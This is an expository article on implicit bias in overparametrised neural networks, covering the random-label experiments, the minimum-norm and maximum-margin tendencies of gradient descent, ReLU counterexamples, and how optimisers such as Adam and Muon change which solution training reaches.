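# Implicit bias in overparametrised neural networks: the roles of optimiser, architecture and initial weights

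## Why fitting the data does not settle what a network learns

In machine learning, implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others when many fit the training data equally well and nobody has specified which to favour. Researchers study it mostly in artificial neural networks, which often have far more parameters than training examples, so the examples alone do not determine which solution the network learns. The subject took its present form in the mid-2010s, after experiments produced results that researchers could not explain with older learning theory. Researchers have since disagreed about where the bias comes from.

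### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. It is made of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple, fixed activation function. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training changes only the weights, also called parameters. The designer chooses the architecture beforehand, which means the number of layers, their widths, the connections between units and the activation function.

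Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which compares the network's outputs on the training examples with the desired outputs and averages the discrepancy. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The review *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent* (Min, MacDonald and Vidal, 2024) gives the rule as θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where θ is all the weights together, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, so its steps need less computation but are noisier. Programmers usually draw the starting weights at random from a bell-shaped distribution,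 a practice known as random initialisation.

A linear model with two weights shows the difficulty. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input x = (1, 2) with the desired output y = 5. Take the loss L = ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² and start both weights at zero, so that the prediction is 0 and the loss is 12.5. The gradient there is (−5, −10), so a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (0.5, 1), which raises the prediction to 2.5 and cuts the loss to 3.125. More steps bring the loss as close to zero as one likes. But the loss is zero whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which holds along a whole line of weight settings, including (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). For the new input (2, 1), these four settings predict 10, 7, 4 and 1, and the training example provides no basis for choosing among them.

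A model is overparametrised if it has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its training data exactly. In practice, people often use the word for any network with many more weights than training examples. Any setting of the weights with zero training error is a fitting solution, which much of the literature calls an interpolating solution.

### The random-label experiment

The aim of training is generalisation, or good performance on examples not used in training. Classical statistical learning theory ties generalisation to a model's capacity, roughly the variety of labellings its functions can reproduce. If capacity is low relative to the number of examples, then with high probability every function the model can represent has nearly the same error on the training data as on new data, so a function that fits the training data well should also generalise. The theory gives no such guarantee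 for a network with twenty weights per example. Practitioners expected such a network to overfit, matching the accidents of its training sample and doing badly on new data.

Adding hidden units to a network that already fits its training data can reduce its error on new data. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) reports experiments on networks with a single hidden layer of increasing size, trained on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs. On the digits, 32 units were enough for zero training error, but the error on new digits kept falling with more units and did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples.

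Two years later, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran a much more demanding test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and made a copy of the training set with every label replaced by a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained the same networks on the true and the random labels with identical settings. Some of the networks were convolutional, which means they apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. Others were fully connected, with every unit in one layer linked to every unit in the next. The table gives the results for training without added safeguards against overfitting. With true labels, training accuracy was 100% in every row.

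| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

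With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the networks had memorised the scrambled labels and learned nothing that carried over to new images. Training took longer than with the true labels by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fit the training set perfectly, whatever the fraction, but test error rose steadily towards that of guessing as the fraction increased.

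The two kinds of run differ only in their labels, so no quantity that depends only on the architecture and the inputs can distinguish the network that generalises from the one that does not. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is one such quantity. It measures how closely the best-fitting function the model can represent agrees, on average, with random labels of +1 or −1 on the n training inputs. If the model can fit every such labelling, its complexity is 1, the maximum, and the bounds based on this measure allow any test error. Uniform stability, a property of the training algorithm that does not depend on the labels, cannot distinguish the two networks for a similar reason.

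The experiment with random labels rules out the idea that SGD limits a network to a small effective capacity, meaning a small part of what it can represent. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. If the reachable set were small, training error and true error would have to be close. Random labels force the true error up to the level of guessing, so the training error would have had to be high as well, but it was close to zero. A network does not need to be especially large to have this much freedom. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of dimension d. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 103,072 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

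The other classical explanation was explicit regularisation, meaning measures that a designer adds to limit how freely a model fits the data. Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss. Dropout blanks out random parts of a layer during training, and data augmentation supplies randomly cropped or recoloured copies of the images. These measures helped, but less than one might expect. Random cropping and weight decay together raised the small Inception network's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, switching off every regulariser lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points to 59.8%, where guessing gives 0.1%. Weight decay prevented AlexNet from fitting random labels, but not the Inception and fully connected networks. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling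 the error on new data. They maintained this conclusion when they republished the work five years later as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, and added that changing the architecture could bring larger gains than regularisers did.

The findings have held up, but not everyone accepts that they required new theory. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) obtains the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model that is not a neural network. It fits noisy labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well. Wilson also points to PAC-Bayes bounds, decades-old generalisation guarantees that depend on the weight a prior gives to each function rather than on how many functions the model can represent. This is a fair correction to the more excited readings of 2016, but it leaves open where a network's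 weighting of functions comes from, given that in most cases no one chose it.

Researchers have since used the random-data test to measure how much transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on strings of random tokens and found that they store at most about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for small transformers trained on random labels, so the figure depends a good deal on the set-up. By either figure, a large language model is not overparametrised relative to the text it first trains on. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or one two-thousandth of that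 text. Theorems about solutions that fit the data apply directly to such a model only when it trains further on a small dataset. Even so, the first training text does not settle what the model learns, because different weight settings can reach about the same loss on it and still disagree on inputs it does not cover.

### Restrictions and preferences

Inductive bias is anything other than the data that determines which rule a learner chooses among those that fit the data. The idea is much older than deep learning. Gordon and Desjardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a learner that must learn which blocks are stable on a table. It has seen a small blue cube that stays in place and a small red sphere that rolls off. "Blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these observations. The two rules make different predictions for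 a small blue sphere, and a learner that considers colour before shape will wrongly predict that it is stable.

An inductive bias can be a restriction or a preference. A restriction makes some functions impossible. For example, no setting of the weights in a linear model will produce a curve. A preference leaves every function available but favours some of them. Wilson's example of a restriction is the convolutional network, which can be made from a fully connected one by deleting some weights and forcing others to be equal. Keeping all the weights and adding a penalty that grows as they depart from the convolutional pattern would turn this restriction into a preference, and the learner could then abandon the pattern if the data did not fit it. The distinction is less clear in trained networks. Wilson cites a finding that vision transformers, which have no convolutional constraint, can treat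 shifted images more consistently after training than convolutional networks do.

The random-label experiment counts against restriction as the whole explanation, since a restriction tight enough to guarantee generalisation would have prevented the networks from fitting noise. This leaves preferences among the fitting solutions to explain the rest. Restrictions still matter, as the table of results shows. The convolutional Inception network and the fully connected networks all fitted the real labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new images differed by more than 30 percentage points. The Inception network was flexible enough to fit the training images and still get the new ones wrong, so its architecture must have affected which fitting solution training reached, as well as which ones existed.

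Implicit bias is a preference among solutions that fit the training data, and it arises from how the network is built, initialised and trained rather than from anything written into the loss. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish it from regularisation proper, which gives up some fit to the training data for a simpler function, whereas implicit bias only selects among functions that fit equally well. The literature uses these terms loosely, and "implicit regularisation" in Zhang and colleagues, as in many later papers, usually means implicit bias in this sense.

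### Where the preference could come from

Before it is trained on any data, a network has an architecture, starting weights and an update rule, which is the algorithm that changes the weights. Together these form its inherited structure. The starting weights are initial conditions that training overwrites, though a trace of them may remain in the final weights. In ordinary training, the architecture and update rule stay fixed throughout. Textbooks have long allowed for more than one source of bias. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), for example, notes that hypotheses and learning algorithms may each have their own biases. Researchers disagree about how much each source contributes.

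The first position gives the main role to the optimiser. Neyshabur and colleagues argued in 2014 that the great majority of solutions that fit the data in a large network would generalise terribly, so the optimisation must be steering towards solutions of low complexity. Zhang and colleagues also looked to the optimiser for an explanation, and much of the mathematics that Min and colleagues review starts from the same idea. Neyshabur and colleagues also trained with conjugate gradients, a different method that used the full dataset at each step, and saw almost identical behaviour. The effect therefore did not depend on the noise in SGD, which is awkward for a narrow version of the view that attributes the effect to that noise.

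On the second view, the architecture determines which of the functions that fit the data a network learns. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) cite work showing that untrained networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions, and they attribute much of that tendency to the ReLU. (Whether simplicity is what makes a network generalise is a separate dispute.) They also used a second training loop to redesign the activation function, and found that different designs could lead networks to rely on different features of the same images.

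The third position emphasises the initial weights. Its main supporters work on meta-learning, which trains a network across many tasks to find initial weights from which it can learn a new task quickly. If those weights can encode enough of a bias, an ordinary architecture with an ordinary optimiser may be able to replace a specialised design. Even when the initial weights are random, their overall scale helps determine whether a network's internal features change much or hardly at all during training, as Min and colleagues describe.

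Many functions can fit the training data perfectly, so a perfect training score is not enough to predict how a model will behave on new inputs. If the optimiser determines which of these functions the network learns, replacing it can change the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs even when the training loss looks the same. If the architecture does, a new activation function can have the same effect. If the starting weights do, predicting the model's behaviour requires knowing what it learned earlier. This matters more when models train on one another's outputs, because a slight bias can then compound from one generation to the next.

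Whether the optimiser or the architecture explains a change in generalisation may also depend on which property of the network is varied. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared networks that SGD had trained to zero error on a few examples with random networks that also fitted them. Making the networks wider improved generalisation, which they attribute to SGD. They attribute the harm from making networks deeper to the architecture, because it was similar in both groups.

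## The first position: gradient descent selects the solution

Neyshabur and colleagues credited the optimiser because they thought most solutions that fit the training data would generalise badly. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues then proved that gradient descent on a simple classifier tends towards one particular solution, which can be worked out without running the algorithm. Other researchers dispute the premise that good solutions are rare, but the theorem does not depend on it.

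### Least squares: the nearest fitting solution

The simplest result concerns a linear model with squared error. Write w·x for the model's prediction, the sum of each weight times the matching input. The loss on n examples is L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², and its gradient is

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Each bracket is a number, so the gradient is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. Each step, and therefore the total change in the weights, is also a sum of multiples of those inputs. The weights can never move in a direction at right angles to all of them.

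This is enough to identify the end point. Let w₀ be the starting weights and w∞ the fitting solution that gradient descent reaches with a small enough step size. Let v be any other fitting solution. Both v and w∞ give the right answer on every training input, so (v − w∞)·xᵢ = 0 for every i. The difference v − w∞ is therefore at right angles to every training input, and also to w∞ − w₀, which is a combination of them. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

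‖v − w₀‖² = ‖v − w∞‖² + ‖w∞ − w₀‖²,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. So v is further from the start than w∞ is. Gradient descent ends at the fitting solution nearest its starting point, and if it starts at zero, that is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the shortest weight vector.

In the earlier example, x = (1, 2) and y = 5, so gradient descent can move the weights only along (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), the weights have the form c(1, 2), which predicts 5c, so training stops at c = 1 with weights (1, 2). This solution has length about 2.24, compared with 5 for (5, 0) and about 3.16 for both (3, 1) and (−1, 3). Starting from (3, 0), the weights have the form (3, 0) + c(1, 2), which predicts 3 + 5c, so training stops at c = 0.4 with weights (3.4, 0.8). This solution is about 0.89 from the starting point, while (3, 1) is 1 away. The quantity 2w₁ − w₂, which measures position at right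 angles to the data, stays at its starting value of 0 in the first run and 6 in the second.

The loss has no term for distance or length, so this is an implicit bias in the strict sense. It also has a benefit when training starts at zero. The predictions for two inputs x and x′ differ by at most ‖w‖ times the distance between the inputs, so the shortest weight vector that fits the data gives the flattest function through it. The bias does not depend on the noise in SGD, because the gradient on a random batch is also a combination of training inputs. Soudry and colleagues note that neither randomness nor momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, changes the solution for least squares. This is consistent with Neyshabur and colleagues' observation that a method using the full dataset at each step behaved much like SGD.

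However, the solution also depends on the starting point. For the new input (2, 1), the first run predicts 4 and the second 7.6, although the model, data and algorithm are the same. An advocate of the optimiser can reply that the rule "go to the nearest solution" comes from gradient descent, and the starting point only determines where distance is measured from. That is reasonable for a linear model, where training can start at zero. In a network with several layers, the gradient is usually zero when all the weights are zero, so training has to start somewhere else.

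Min and colleagues give a more general version of the theorem for models that compute a linear prediction from their weights in a roundabout way, for example by multiplying weights together. Let θ be the weights and w = f(θ) the linear predictor they produce. A gradient step on θ moves w by the usual gradient multiplied by a matrix H = JJᵀ, where J holds the derivatives of w with respect to θ. Suppose that along the path of training the inverse of H is the matrix of second derivatives of some convex (bowl-shaped) function ψ(w). Then, if training in infinitesimally small steps reaches a fitting solution, that solution is the nearest to the start as measured by

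D(w, w₀) = ψ(w) − ψ(w₀) − ∇ψ(w₀)·(w − w₀).

When ψ(w) = ½‖w‖², this is half the squared distance, which recovers the least-squares result. Other designs give other measures of distance, so the same update rule can lead to a different solution. Min and colleagues add that a suitable ψ exists only for very specific network structures.

### Classification: the widest margin

In two-class classification, the label y is +1 or −1 and a linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. A common loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u = y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right. Suppose some weight vector w* classifies every training example correctly. Multiplying w* by ever larger numbers then brings the loss as close to zero as one likes, but no finite weights make it exactly zero. Soudry and colleagues show that the gradient cannot be zero at finite weights either, because its product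 with w* is a sum of strictly negative terms. Gradient descent with small enough steps still drives the gradient towards zero, which can only happen if the weights grow without limit.

The length of w has no effect on which labels the classifier predicts. Its direction, w/‖w‖, settles them all. Any direction that separates the two classes would bring the loss to zero if the weights kept growing along it, so the loss alone leaves the choice of direction open, just as squared error left open the choice of a point on the line. Soudry and colleagues proved that the weights after t steps have the form

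w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the solution to the problem

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and in the worst case grows only like log log t, so the direction of w(t) tends to that of ŵ. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training example. For ŵ it equals 1/‖ŵ‖, so making ŵ as short as possible makes the margin as wide as possible. The hard-margin support vector machine, which was familiar long before deep learning, is explicitly designed to find this separator.

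This happens because the logistic loss is close to e⁻ᵘ for large u, so each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e⁻ᵘ. If two examples have u = 1 and u = 2, the one closer to the boundary contributes about 2.7 times as much as the other. If the weights become ten times longer, the values become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. As the weights grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, known as support vectors, and the direction of the weights becomes a combination of those examples with nonnegative coefficients. This is the first-order condition for the margin problem, and because the problem is convex, any point that meets the condition is a solution. The weights grow like log t for the same reason. When they are near ŵ log t, the closest examples have u near log t and contribute about 1/t to the gradient, and steps proportional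 to 1/t add up to log t.

Suppose the single input (1, 2) now has the label +1. The margin problem has the solution ŵ = (0.2, 0.4), which points along (1, 2). Starting from (3, 0), gradient descent again produces weights of the form (3, 0) + c(1, 2), but c now grows without bound instead of stopping at 0.4, so the contribution of (3, 0) to the direction shrinks to zero. In linear classification, unlike in regression, the limiting direction does not depend on the starting weights. It also does not depend on the step size, as long as the step size is small enough.

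The weights approach this limit very slowly, however. In this example they start about 63 degrees away from the direction of ŵ. They are still 10 degrees away when the output reaches 34 and the loss is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. By the time they are within 6 degrees, the output is about 57 and the loss about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁵. Soudry and colleagues proved that, for almost every dataset, the gap between the two directions after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. Halving the gap therefore means squaring the number of steps.

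Soudry and colleagues used the theorem to explain why it helps to keep training after the training error has reached zero, and why the loss on held-out data can rise while accuracy improves. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theorem explains the rising loss well, because every misclassified image adds more to the loss as the weights grow. It explains the accuracy less well, because most of the improvement came before the phase that the theorem describes. The error had already dropped to 9.1% by pass 400, when the network still got 0.07% of its training images wrong, and it hardly changed between pass 2,000 (8.92%) and pass 4,000.

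Two further findings support the view that the optimiser selects the solution. First, Soudry and colleagues cite earlier work by Rosset and colleagues on logistic-type losses with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. As that penalty shrinks to zero, the best solution tends to the same maximum-margin direction that gradient descent reaches without any penalty. Second, the limit depends on the optimiser. On a small two-dimensional dataset, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam also separated the classes perfectly but did not converge to the maximum-margin line.

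### Networks with several layers

The argument extends, in a weaker form, to networks whose output scales in a simple way with their weights. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c:

Φ(cθ; x) = cᵏ Φ(θ; x),

where Φ is the network's output. A ReLU network with k layers is homogeneous if it has no bias terms, which are constants added to a unit's input. Doubling all the weights in a three-layer network of this kind multiplies its output by eight. The predicted labels stay the same, so once again only the direction of the weights matters. To compare directions, researchers use the normalised margin, the smallest value of yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) over the training set divided by ‖θ‖ᵏ.

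Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. They used a smoothed version because the normalised margin itself can decrease for short periods. For the exponential loss summed over the examples, the smoothed margin is log(1/L(θ)) divided by ‖θ‖ᵏ, and its difference from the true normalised margin vanishes as the weights grow.

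The proof splits each movement of the weights into a part that lengthens them and a part that turns them. Lengthening never reduces the smoothed margin, and turning always raises it, by an amount that depends on the square of the turn. But the margin has an upper limit, so the weights cannot keep turning at the same rate for ever as they lengthen. When they have almost stopped turning, the gradient points along the weights themselves, and this is close to the first-order condition for a margin problem like the linear one:

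minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Points that satisfy the condition are called Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points. Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights keep returning to is the direction of a KKT point.

This left open the possibility that the weights never settle on one direction. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function, shaped like a Mexican hat, on which the direction circles forever. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) ruled this out for networks made of the usual layers by showing that the path traced by θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, because functions built from ReLUs, products, exponentials and the like cannot oscillate endlessly. Their proof assumes that the network already classifies the training data correctly, but places no condition on its width or on how its initial weights were drawn.

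Both papers include experiments that go beyond the theorems. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with and without bias terms, and the normalised margin kept growing in both cases. It grew slowly at a constant learning rate. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it grew much faster and the training loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Ji and Telgarsky tracked the margins of all the CIFAR training images in DenseNet, a network with bias terms and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers. The margins also stabilised in this network, although the theorem does not cover it.

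The conditions still exclude much of what is used in practice. Most modern networks, including transformers, have skip connections and are not homogeneous in this sense. For ReLU networks, the proofs of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky concern gradient flow, an idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They also apply only after the network has fitted its data, when it has already done much of its learning, and they describe its behaviour as time goes to infinity. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, accordingly treats the bias of the training algorithm as one of several partial explanations, each valid under its own assumptions.

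### When the limit is not the widest margin

In a linear classifier, the margin problem is convex, so any solution that meets the first-order condition is optimal. In a network, meeting that condition guarantees much less, just as a zero gradient may mark a saddle point rather than a minimum. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) examined how much less in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*. Srebro, who helped start this line of work, also helped establish some of its sharpest limits.

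Their main counterexample has two ReLU neurons and two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. Suppose that initially the first neuron is active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the second is active on neither. The second neuron contributes nothing to the output and gets no gradient, so its weights never change, and the first must fit both inputs alone. The first neuron's input weights tend to the direction (0, 1), which is nearly at right angles to both inputs, so the network needs large weights, with a squared length of 8, to output 1 on each. If each neuron fitted one input instead, a squared length of about 3.9 would be enough.

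The limiting network satisfies the first-order condition, but it is not even a local optimum, because a small change that brings the second neuron into use reduces the norm of the weights without breaking any constraint. Vardi and colleagues show that moving the two inputs closer to opposite directions can make the shortfall arbitrarily large. Under standard random initialisation, the two neurons begin in this arrangement with a fixed positive probability, and small changes to the inputs do not remove the problem.

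A second counterexample uses the input (1, 2) again, with the label +1, in a network that predicts u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. If training starts with u = v = (1, 0), then u₂ and v₂ both stay at zero, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. The network therefore never uses the second input coordinate, even though it is the larger one. An output of 1 requires weights with a squared length of at least 2 if the network uses only the first coordinate, but at least 1 if it uses only the second.

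Gradient flow does reach the widest margin in fully connected networks without activation functions, whatever their depth. It also does so in two-layer linear networks with some connections missing, provided that no weights are shared and no hidden neuron's weights vanish in the limit. These conditions exclude the example just given. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, Vardi and colleagues need a stronger condition, that every hidden neuron has a non-zero input on every training example. Even then, they guarantee only a local optimum.

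These results considerably weaken the first position for networks. In linear classification, the optimiser determines the limit, and the starting weights don't affect it. In a ReLU network there may be many KKT points, and the starting weights help to determine which one training approaches. Training is still biased towards a wide margin, since the smoothed margin can only increase, but the width it reaches depends on the starting weights as well as the optimiser.

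### Regression with ReLU neurons

Squared error is harder still. A single ReLU neuron predicts max(0, w·x). On the original example, x = (1, 2) and y = 5, a neuron that starts at (3, 0) is active, so it follows the same path as the linear model and ends at (3.4, 0.8). If it starts at (−3, 0) instead, w·x is −3, so the output and the gradient are both zero. The weights never move, even though the nearest solution that fits the example is (−1.4, 3.2).

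With several data points, neurons can also switch off for some examples partway through training. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier results in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*. Vardi and Shamir showed in 2021, using three data points in three dimensions, that the rule for a linear model fails in the worst case even for a single ReLU neuron that reaches a global minimum of the loss. The weights still end at most twice as far from their start as the nearest such minimum. But when all the training inputs are at right angles to one another, Boursier and colleagues proved in 2022, training reaches the minimum-norm solution.

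Lai and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which the inputs are random and have so many dimensions that they are almost, but not exactly, at right angles to each other. They proved that, with high probability, gradient descent on one ReLU neuron then ends at a distance of order √(n/‖λ‖₁) from the minimum-norm solution, where n is the number of examples and ‖λ‖₁ is the total variance of the inputs. For inputs with d independent coordinates of variance 1, this is √(n/d). They obtained the same rate for two neurons with opposite signs, one of which fits the positive labels and the other the negative ones.

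The gap arises early in training. A single neuron with a positive sign cannot produce negative outputs, so its best output for an example with a negative label is zero. All the examples are active at the start, and the first step pushes the pre-activations of those with negative labels below zero. These examples then stop contributing to the gradient, and later steps never remove what the first step added to the weights because of them. If all the labels are positive, this does not happen, and a single neuron reaches the minimum-norm solution exactly.

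Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close, and the absolute distance between them is small. But as the dimension grows, the length of the minimum-norm solution shrinks at the same rate as this distance, so the gap does not become negligible relative to that length if the proportions of positive and negative labels stay the same. The result supports a strong pull towards small weights, but not near-equality with the minimum-norm solution.

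The result also needs favourable conditions. The starting weights must be small and must make every neuron active on every example. In simulations with random starts, Lai and colleagues found that a positive example that was inactive at the start stayed inactive, so training stopped at a poorer solution. Only the neurons' input weights are trained, and the step size must lie within a set range. The most demanding condition is that the number of input dimensions must exceed a constant times the square of the number of examples. For 50,000 training images, that means more than 2.5 billion dimensions, whereas a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072.

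## How the optimiser, step size and noise change the result

If the optimiser determines which fitting solution training reaches, a different optimiser should reach a different solution. The running example, with x = (1, 2) and y = 5, shows this. Sign descent keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount at each step:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η sign(∇L(wₜ)).

At (0, 0) the prediction is too low and both gradient entries are negative, so sign descent raises the two weights by equal amounts. When both weights equal c, the prediction is 3c, so training stops at c = 5/3. (The step size has to shrink towards the end, or the weights oscillate around the solution.) This solution, (5/3, 5/3), is slightly longer than the (1, 2) that gradient descent reached from the same start, at 2.36 against 2.24, but its largest weight is 1.67 instead of 2. No fitting solution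 has a smaller largest weight, because if neither weight exceeds m, the prediction w₁ + 2w₂ cannot exceed 3m. For the new input (2, 1), sign descent predicts 5 and gradient descent predicts 4.

### Steepest descent in a chosen norm

The direction of fastest decrease depends on the norm used to measure the length of a step, and it is the negative gradient only for the ordinary Euclidean norm. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, write the general step as −ηΔ, where Δ is the vector of norm at most 1 that has the largest inner product with the gradient G. If the norm is the largest absolute coordinate, every coordinate of Δ can have size 1, so the best Δ is sign(G).

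Adam, for years the default optimiser for large networks, is close to sign descent. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by −η m/√v. While a weight's gradient stays roughly constant, m is close to the gradient and √v to its absolute value, so m/√v is close to +1 or −1.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, as are those of V, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. These numbers, the singular values, are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors in particular directions, and the largest is its spectral norm. Muon replaces all the singular values of the averaged gradient with 1 and steps along the resulting matrix, UVᵀ, so it moves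 as far in directions where the gradient is weak as in those where it is strong. Developers have used it to train language models including DeepSeek-V4.

| Measure of length | Direction of the step | Optimisers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Euclidean) length | G divided by its length | Gradient descent |
| Largest coordinate | sign(G) | Sign descent, approximately Adam |
| Spectral norm | UVᵀ | Muon |

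In the running example, Muon behaves like gradient descent. The two weights form a matrix with one row, whose only singular value is its length, so Muon only rescales the gradient and ends at (1, 2). Muon can differ from gradient descent only when a matrix has at least two rows and two columns.

Earlier work had shown that, in linear classification, steepest descent in a given norm tends to the separator with the widest margin in that norm. With the single input (1, 2) labelled +1, gradient descent tends to the direction of (0.2, 0.4) and sign descent to that of (1/3, 1/3). Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended this to networks in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They proved that the direction of the weights tends to a KKT point of the margin problem that Lyu and Li had found for gradient descent, with the norm replaced by the largest absolute value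 of any weight for Adam and the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix for Muon.

The conditions are stricter than Lyu and Li's. The network must be homogeneous and its output must vary smoothly with the weights, so the squared ReLU qualifies but the ordinary ReLU does not. Steps must be infinitesimally small, and the learning rate must decay faster than t^(1/k − 1), where k is the power with which the output scales, but slowly enough that its total over time is infinite. A rate of 1/t satisfies both requirements when k is greater than 1. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the weights settle on a direction that classifies every example correctly, which Ji and Telgarsky had proved for gradient descent. As with gradient descent, the margin at a KKT point may be much smaller than the widest possible.

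In practice, programmers run Muon on the weight matrices and Adam on everything else. Gronich and Vardi show that this combination has its own norm, in which the spectral part is multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. This ratio, which people tune for speed, therefore also affects which solution training approaches.

Gronich and Vardi tested the theory on two-layer networks that classified 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd, training each one until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent had the widest margin when measured by Euclidean length, Adam and sign descent with momentum when measured by the largest coordinate, and Muon when measured by the spectral norm. The pattern also held with ordinary ReLUs, although an extra condition their proof needs appeared to fail there.

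### Muon as programmers run it

Computing UVᵀ exactly at every step takes a lot of computation, so the standard implementation approximates it. It divides the gradient by its length plus a small constant ε = 10⁻⁷, which prevents division by zero, and then applies a fixed polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that these shortcuts change the limit in linear classification, where Muon with a positive ε and a fixed number of polynomial applications tends to the same direction as gradient descent.

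The gradient shrinks towards zero as the loss does. Once its length is far smaller than the constant ε, dividing the gradient by its length plus ε is nearly the same as dividing it by ε. The polynomial is also nearly linear close to zero, so the update becomes a fixed multiple of the gradient plus an error of the order of the gradient's squared length. These errors have a finite sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent path. Because both grow without limit, their directions converge.

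Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the running example whose input is a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal. Gradient descent gives diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and exact Muon gives equal weights. With a positive ε, the ratio in their simulations drifted towards 2, sooner when ε was larger. With ε set to zero and five rounds of the standard polynomial, the ratio stays between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither max-margin solution and gives the smaller input the larger weight. They could recover the spectral limit with a simpler polynomial by adding rounds during training, but their schedule calls for 63 rounds by step 300,000.

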